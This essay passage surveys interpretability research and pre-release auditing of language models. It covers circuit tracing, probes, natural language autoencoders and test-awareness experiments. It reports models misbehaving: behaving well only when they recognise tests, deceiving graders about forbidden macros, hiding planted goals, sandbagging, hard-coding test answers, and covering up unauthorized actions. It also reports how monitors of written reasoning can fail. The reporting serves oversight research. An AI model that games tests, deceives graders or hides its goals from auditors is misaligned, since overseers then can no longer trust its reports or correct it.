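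The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appeared unexpectedly in citations of the scientific journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model work out the year from the volume number. Volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Caruana's main argument for readable models was that people don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. Tracing a deep network can sometimes offer the same advantage. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

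The graph instead showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model ended the line with "habit". They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended the next line with the inserted word. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the others, or the model does not always plan.

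### How much the method explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. The examples show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme or reasons in two steps, but not how often it does so.

The transcoder is also an imperfect substitute for the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often a model with its neurons replaced predicted the same next token as the original. For a small research model with 18 layers, the two agreed on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku, so agreement is probably lower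 for Haiku.

A graph for one prompt always gives the original model's answer because the error nodes make up any difference, so that agreement is not evidence that the graph is faithful. Removing features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions gives better evidence. Across pairs of features, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse after many layers.

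Freezing attention leaves a particularly large gap in the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked that option as correct, but not how the model had recognized the right date, because that happened in the attention step. In another test, they disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but nearly everything in the graph for the disguised words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. A safety team would most want to understand how a model handles unusual requests like this one.

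The features may not be natural units. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none. Each "say during" feature covered only some contexts, and larger dictionaries split the contexts more finely. Human labels add further errors. When the researchers relied on examples of text, they mislabeled some arithmetic features, such as one for adding 6 and 9 that they thought recognized sums ending in 5. They discovered these mistakes by checking the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but a feature for something like polite refusals can't be checked so thoroughly.

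Anthropic estimated that this analysis takes a person a few hours for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours for 50 words, an analyst would need 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, for the 5,000 words that a model might write while solving a hard problem. People outside Anthropic can try the method on models with publicly downloadable weights, using the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

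### A simpler tool did better

In the same month as Anthropic's papers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a discouraging result about sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to use a model's internal activity to detect harmful intent in users' messages. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a logistic regression fitted to the model's activity on examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless.

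The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of messages absent from its training data. The team then fitted similar classifiers to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activity. A single feature was not enough, and about 20 together did well on messages like those in the training data but distinctly worse on new kinds. Training an autoencoder specifically on conversations closed only about half the gap. The features had apparently lost some of the information the probe used.

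This comparison has limits because the two tools do different jobs. A probe needs labeled examples, so someone has to decide beforehand to look for harmful intent. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. An autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had listed, as circuit tracing did with the planned rhyme. Anthropic was still developing autoencoders in 2026, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool. But when a developer already knows what to detect, the result supports using a probe, which also needs much less computation.

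The result fits the shift to practical problems that Lewis Smith and his colleagues at DeepMind announced that December. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the shift, Nanda (2025) gave another example of a simpler tool doing better. In Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, adding a chosen pattern to the model's activity had worked better than more complex methods.

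### What a full explanation would take

Better transcoders would reduce the errors, but there are other obstacles to completely explaining a network, including the amount of computation required. Researchers often want to find the smallest part of a network that produces some behavior by itself. A network of 300 neurons has 2^300 possible parts, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can check them all. In a 2025 paper, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of this search are NP-hard or worse, so even clever methods will probably take impractically long on some networks.

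These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. The same researchers also identified a fast search that guarantees less. If neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, the behavior must disappear at some point, because the complete network shows it and an empty one doesn't. A program can find such a point among a million neurons with about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons left just before that point are enough to produce the behavior, and at least one of them is essential to it. But many of the others may be unnecessary, so the answer could still be far too large to read.

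Another obstacle is that the right explanation may not be unique. Consider a network that answers yes when exactly one of two switches is on. It might compute "at least one is on, but not both", or it might compute "the left without the right, or the right without the left". The two procedures always give the same answers. Also in 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical tasks like this one, keeping the networks small enough to check every possible explanation. They found that many parts of one network could each reproduce its behavior perfectly, and that several procedures could fit a single part. More than one explanation remained even when they required each to predict the effects of changes inside the network.

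Several explanations could fit the same network, just as many models in the Rashomon set for predicting reoffending fit the same data. Someone who only wants to control the network can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of a change. The choice of explanation matters more to someone who wants the reason for a decision, because two investigators could give different reasons that both pass the usual tests.

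Researchers also need a way to measure how much of a network they have understood. In 2024 Gross and colleagues suggested using the length of a mathematical proof. They trained small networks, built like language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. The network directs its attention to the largest number and then copies it. Someone who knows this can check the two steps separately, and most of the work then involves only the 4,096 possible pairs of numbers.

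The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. A proof is a stricter test of an explanation than a convincing diagram, because a mistaken explanation would not yield a valid proof. But even these tiny networks contained small irregularities that followed no pattern. A proof has to assume the worst case for each one, and together these assumptions weakened the guarantees considerably. A short proof of this kind would probably guarantee nothing useful about Haiku, where error nodes represent more than a fifth of the activity by the transcoder's measure.

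### Networks built to be read

Rudin would advise avoiding these problems by building a readable network in the first place. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in November 2025 with language models in which nearly all the connections are zero. A neuron in an ordinary model is connected to thousands of others. In the sparsest of the new models, only about one connection in a thousand remained, so each neuron was connected to few others and had less room to mix unrelated concepts.

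The researchers tested the models on simple tasks in the programming language Python. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. They could follow the whole procedure:

1. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. At the end of the text, attention uses the output of the detector to find the opening mark.
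3. Attention copies the kind of mark to the current position, and the model writes the matching one.

Across such tasks, the set of parts needed to produce the behavior was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. Researchers can study this model directly, without a substitute such as a transcoder that might behave differently from the original.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary one with the same ability, and the models that the team could read were tiny by commercial standards. A company that replaced its leading language model with one of these would have a much less capable product, so the small accuracy differences found in credit scoring do not apply to language models.

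Other designers keep most of the network unchanged but make it pass its predictions through concepts that people can inspect. In 2023 Hewitt and colleagues built the Backpack model, which gives each word several learned meanings and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. It needed 170 million adjustable numbers to match an ordinary model with 124 million. In 2026 Guide Labs, a company whose chief executive is Julius Adebayo, who tested saliency maps, released a much larger model that predicts mainly from a large set of concepts, many of which people had labeled. The company says the model has about 90% of the ability of comparable models.

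These drawbacks are far smaller than those of a sparse model, but the concept-based model is also far less readable. A person can see that the concept "contract law" raised the probability of a word, and can remove that concept. But a deep network still determines how strongly each concept applies, and nobody can follow how it does so. Prototype networks for medical images have the same limitation.

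### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team followed DeepMind's in moving away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey, who had led the study of Haiku, acknowledges that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but he also gives reasons that have more to do with what Anthropic needs.

Claude and other AI systems have done things their developers did not want, including attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up unauthorized actions. When this happens, investigators want to know why the model did it, and the public wants an explanation it can understand. Anthropic also needs to notice bad behavior during training and predict how further training will change a model.

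A partial account is enough for each of these tasks. Waymo's engineers learned why cars were passing school buses by looking at one output of one part of the software, and an investigator may need to know only whether a model represented an action as forbidden when taking it. But the method has to be fast enough for long records of a model's work, and circuit tracing is slow even for a single sentence.

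Reading what a model writes is quicker than tracing its computation, but newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Turning activity into text

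Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's activity directly into words. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that these tools are appealing because the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs still needs a lot of interpretation.

The simplest of these tools, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, produces a list of single words. It estimates how a small change in activity at one layer would affect what the model writes later, and averages these estimates over many positions in many texts. The average can then be applied to new activity to find the words that this activity makes more likely, which can include an intermediate step that the model never writes down. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version. Some positions give very noisy estimates, so the new lens sorts the activity into clusters, calculates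 an average for each and mostly ignores the clusters that work badly. It revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further and produce whole paragraphs. Their method uses the same idea as a sparse autoencoder but replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary language:

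1. Take the activity h at one token in the model under study.
2. Give it to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, which writes a description z.
3. Give only the description to another copy, the reconstructor, which tries to recover the original activity.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt.

Selbæk and Hammer tested explanations of tabular models on the same principle, by rebuilding the predictions from the explanation alone. Here the score is

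1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activity)

A score of 0 means the description is no help, and 1 means it allows a perfect reconstruction. The two copies were first trained on another Claude model's summaries of the text, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score highly and still be false, because the verbalizer is rewarded for whatever helps the reconstructor. The two could in principle develop a private code in which "Tuesday" stands for anger. The descriptions stay readable because of the verbalizer's initial training and a penalty for drifting from its earlier style, but they still contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general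 theme is usually right even when such details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens.

Alternatively, researchers can train a model to answer questions about a network's internal activity, using cases where they already know the answers. They can easily count its mistakes in those cases. But they mostly want to ask questions whose answers nobody knows, such as why a network broke a rule, and the training gives less assurance that the model will answer those correctly.

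Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their descriptions by other means. They returned to the couplet about the carrot, using the larger model Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activity at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and used the reconstructor to turn both the original and the edited description back into activity. Then they added the difference between the two to the model's own activity. This made the model end its line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but it worked only about half the time and sometimes produced nonsense. The description had captured something that affected the rhyme, but not the whole plan.

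A practical case gives better evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the writer for a native Russian speaker before it reached that word, and it still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. The faulty data confirmed the explanation independently, much as new photographs confirmed some of the guesses about men's and women's eyes, so the explanation did not have to be accurate in every detail.

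Investigators cannot always confirm a description this way. The descriptions have also helped them work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to hide a goal, but in that case the researchers already knew the answer. When a description suggests that a deployed model has a bad motive, there may be no training file or known answer to check it against. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor its deployed models, though Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

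## Releasing a language model: looking for goals that tests may miss

Before releasing a language model, a careful company gives it chances to do harm and watches what it does. For example, testers might let it find files that show its own misconduct, along with an easy way to delete them. Recent models often notice that these situations are invented. Fortune (2025) reports that during a test of political flattery, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the user was probably testing it and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

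Waymo's crash figures come from real trips, so they don't depend on whether its cars drive differently during tests. A company that counts a language model's errors before release, however, could underestimate how many it will make afterward if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

### The argument from test recognition

Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and misbehaves at a rate q when it doesn't. If it recognizes a share r of the tests, the testers will see

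measured rate = (1 − r) × q

When r is 80% and q is 5%, the measured rate is 1%, but the rate in real use is 5%. If the model recognizes every test, the measured rate is zero, however large q is.

When a model writes down its suspicion, testers can set that test aside and count only the others. They can't do this if the model recognizes a test without writing so. They would then need to find out what its internal activity represents, which is the main reason for thinking that a release decision requires interpretability. The argument has four premises, and the evidence for them varies:

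1. Models can tell many tests from real use. Their own written remarks are strong evidence for this.
2. They sometimes do so without writing it down. The evidence is indirect but comes from several kinds of experiment.
3. Recognizing a test changes what they do. Experiments on Sonnet 4.5 support this, though the effects were modest.
4. Some failures would be too costly to learn from after release. This is a forecast about more capable systems. Models have already attacked real people's computer systems, but their developers could still investigate and make changes.

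The conclusion also assumes that nothing else can fill the gap, such as more realistic tests or a slow release under close monitoring.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes an experiment on the third premise:

1. The researchers looked for patterns in the model's activity that might stand for being in a test. Some were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Four of these had become more active on such tests during training.
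2. They made other patterns by subtraction. They recorded the activity for a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and for a matching sentence about an AI having a conversation, and took the difference, v.
3. While the model worked through a test, they subtracted a multiple of one pattern from its activity h at every token, so that h became h − αv.
4. They adjusted α by hand, because a small value did nothing and a large one made the model write nonsense.

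They then compared the model's actions with and without the change. In the first test in the table, the model had 100 chances to do something unethical in its own interest. Sonnet 4 is an earlier model.

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was a test | Harmful actions, unchanged | Harmful actions, most effective suppression | Harmful actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
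| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the self-interest test, the rate of harmful actions was between 0% and 5% for most of the 14 patterns. Subtracting ten randomly chosen features at the same strength produced no harmful actions, so arbitrary disturbance of the model does not explain the result. But the patterns might have included something about ethics as well as tests. In one case, the unchanged model refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. With a test-related pattern suppressed, it did its routine tasks and deleted the files without writing any reasoning about them. Anthropic accepts that the change may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

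The result doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.5 was concealing a plan, since recognizing a test might just remind a model of its ethical principles. In longer simulated conversations, suppression mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing its own goals. Without suppression, the patterns also explained little of the variation in an earlier version's behavior.

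Anthropic concluded that the model's good behavior depended partly on recognizing tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways, because even with the patterns suppressed it did no worse than Sonnet 4. The comparison may slightly favor Sonnet 4, since it could have recognized some tests too and nobody suppressed its patterns. Even if the model behaves the same in real use, 100 tests without a harmful action rule out only rates of harmful action above about 3%, by the formula for cars with no fatalities.

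Anthropic released the model and recommended that audits of internal activity become standard before the release of leading models. The experiment had given it a rough idea of how far to discount the good test results. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to report in full one set of results, from scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because it did not think they were worth it. In a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the model often wrote that it recognized the scenarios. Anthropic expected that the model also recognized them when it didn't say so.

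### Suspicions that a model does not write down

By 2026 Anthropic could look more directly for suspicions that a model had not written down, using the tool that turns the model's activity into descriptions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to replace it. It did not blackmail him. In one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activity included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

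Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by taking 50 random tokens from each response, generating a description for each token, and counting the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of the responses were test-aware by this measure. On seven of those 10, the model had never written that it was in a test. Anthropic reports that 16% of responses were test-aware on a test of whether the model would do something destructive while coding, and 26% on a well-known set of programming problems. In real conversations on Claude's website, the figure was under 1%.

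Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognized a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. It rose when they added a test-related pattern to the model's activity and fell when they subtracted it. It also stayed level or fell when they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, though some of these differences could be due to chance. On the blackmail test, the measure was too low, showing less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. The measure is therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognizes one.

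More realistic tests are the main alternative to looking inside the model, and here the two methods complemented each other. Rewriting a question takes little effort, and the internal measurement lets testers check whether the new version still looks like a test to the model. They could instead ask the model afterwards whether it thought the situation was a test, but this relies on an honest answer. Asking may also lead the model to notice clues it had missed.

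The same tool has helped investigators judge why a model did something. One training task barred Claude Mythos Preview from using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. It wrote nothing about its reasons, but the tool's descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph confirmed that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. Whether a model planned to deceive or only failed to mention something could matter in a release decision.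 But the researchers' conclusion depends on where one word appears in descriptions that often contain invented details.

Anthropic has kept checking newer models. Its mid-2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model writes about being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. The model also appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, though Anthropic has seen only modest effects on its behavior. Another Anthropic system card, for a different model, has separate sections on suppressing the internal signs of a test and on monitoring chosen features, and it includes a comparison of features between models. In all of these cases, Anthropic was assessing its own products.

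### A model trained to hide its goal

A model that can recognize tests would be most dangerous if it had a bad goal to hide. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted such a goal in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to test whether investigators could discover it. The goal was to please reward models, which grade a language model's answers in place of people during training.

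First, the team trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The team used the other five to test whether the model had learned a general goal, since a model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not act on them.

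Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were the key to finding it. Unusual prompts sometimes helped as well. When researchers had the model continue a text about an assistant instead of answering as one, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the biases.

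People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to play it repeatedly. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent's success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

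These early successes also depended on the sparse autoencoder's training data. The agent could win with an autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but not with one trained on data that left out the invented study. The autoencoder may have worked mostly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents, which wouldn't help much if a real model's bad goal came from very rare data or from no particular documents.

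Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They trained the tool that writes descriptions only on general text, gave it to a newer agent, and kept the agent away from the model's training data. The agent found the goal 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% when it used other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the descriptions for that response and found a reference to known biases of reward models.

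The tool helped less in other respects. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agent found. When the researchers applied it to a later layer of the network, it revealed individual biases but not the goal behind them. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost immediately, so the descriptions were nearly a distraction.

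Anthropic's models are hard for outsiders to study, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model acted on biases left out of its training, so it had apparently learned the general goal. After training against confessions, it almost never revealed the goal, whatever prompts the researchers tried. They found one sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when the model acted on many different biases. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and nobody tested whether an investigator would have understood what it meant.

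### Fifty-six hidden behaviors

An investigator who can find one planted goal may miss others. *AuditBench* therefore provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

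| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automatically varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Automatically varied prompts for the model to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Automatically varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A pattern added to the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model. Internal tools helped in some cases. For one model, chat alone revealed a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. But supplying varied openings for the model's answers raised it to 15. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behavior from example conversations and received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessions. For these models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

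A tool can reveal the right clue without helping the investigator. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing the test cases' answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The honesty pattern did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

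UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, got nearly the opposite result in another game in December 2025. Its investigators looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of ability. Methods that examined the model only from outside were largely ineffective. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders were useful, though their results were easily distorted and they missed some cases.

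The difference probably comes from what the models were hiding. A model that flatters people or favors one country will eventually show it if someone asks enough varied questions. But a sandbagging model's wrong answers can look like those of a model that lacks the ability. The institute's models hid their abilities behind a password, so varied questions would not reveal much unless one happened to include the password. Internal tools seem most valuable when a model's behavior looks innocent.

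Both games may differ from real cases in difficulty. Narrow training like that used in *AuditBench* tends to change a small, readable part of a network, so planted behaviors could be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. The institute points out that a truly deceptive model would have to reason about when to fail, so it might be easier to catch than one with a password.

A release decision also depends on how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden goal, and an audit finds 42% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 3% chance of having a hidden goal, down from 5%. To lower that chance to 0.1%, the audit would have to find about 98% of hidden goals. A real audit would also raise some false alarms, and in these games the investigators usually know there is something to find.

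### Reading what the model writes

When a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, a person or another AI system can read the text, which takes much less work than studying the model's internal activity. A model that writes about cheating a grader, for example, is easier to catch this way. For many investigations, the written reasoning may be all the explanation anyone needs.

Written reasoning does not make a model interpretable, though, because it comes from the same network that nobody can follow. Claude said it had carried the 1 in an addition, but that did not match how it calculated the sum. Opus 4.6 wrote nothing about a test in the blackmail transcript. Anthropic acknowledges in the Sonnet 4.5 card that it has no good method for deciding when to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

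UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists three jobs for oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Models' written reasoning can help with all three, but Lindsey's comparison of Claude Mythos 5.2 with earlier models suggests that this reasoning is becoming less complete. Models might also learn to control what their reasoning shows, which would make it less reliable. Developers therefore have good reason to preserve honest written reasoning while they improve their tools for examining models' internals.

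### Amodei's target and Nanda's objection

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei argues that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can influence the order in which things are built. He wants interpretability to arrive before much more powerful models do. According to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025), he set his company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. He also wrote that he was "very concerned" about deploying such systems without a better understanding of how they work, given how central they will be to the economy and national security.

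Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, responded the next month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to judge the safety of systems far more capable than people, but he still considers interpretability worth funding as one layer of defense among several. Nanda originally wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. He later corrected it because Amodei had not explicitly made that claim, and added that he had once held that view himself. They still disagree, mostly about how reliable the methods can become.

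Several weak checks can make a fairly strong one if they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss 40% of hidden goals, together they miss only 6.4%. But two methods that both depend on finding a suspicious training document would tend to fail together. Methods that use different kinds of evidence are therefore worth developing, even when one currently scores best. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommends such a mixture and calls himself a convert to linear probes, which he finds boring but effective.

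A company that finds a deceptive model may have to convince other people, and a commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that evidence from inside the network would do so. A record of the model deleting files is easier to show to a regulator than a pattern of numbers with a label that researchers chose. The faulty Russian training data suggests one way around this, since the internal evidence led researchers to a fault that anyone could check.

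Similar doubts led DeepMind to turn to practical problems in December 2025. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which Nanda cited in his talk about the change, fits the new approach. The researchers used a simple method to study a specific safety question, and they could measure the result by counting harmful actions, without needing a full account of the network.

The evidence available in December 2026 suggests that Anthropic has not reached Amodei's target. Its tool for writing descriptions found the planted goal in at most 15% of attempts without the training data, and Lindsey cautions against relying mainly on such tools. The company has about a year left if the target includes all of 2027. Its interpretability team's recent change of priorities could help, because detecting a problem is easier than explaining a whole network. But researchers can count the problems they miss only when they have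 planted them, so any claim to detect most problems in a real model will depend on how closely the planted problems resemble real ones.
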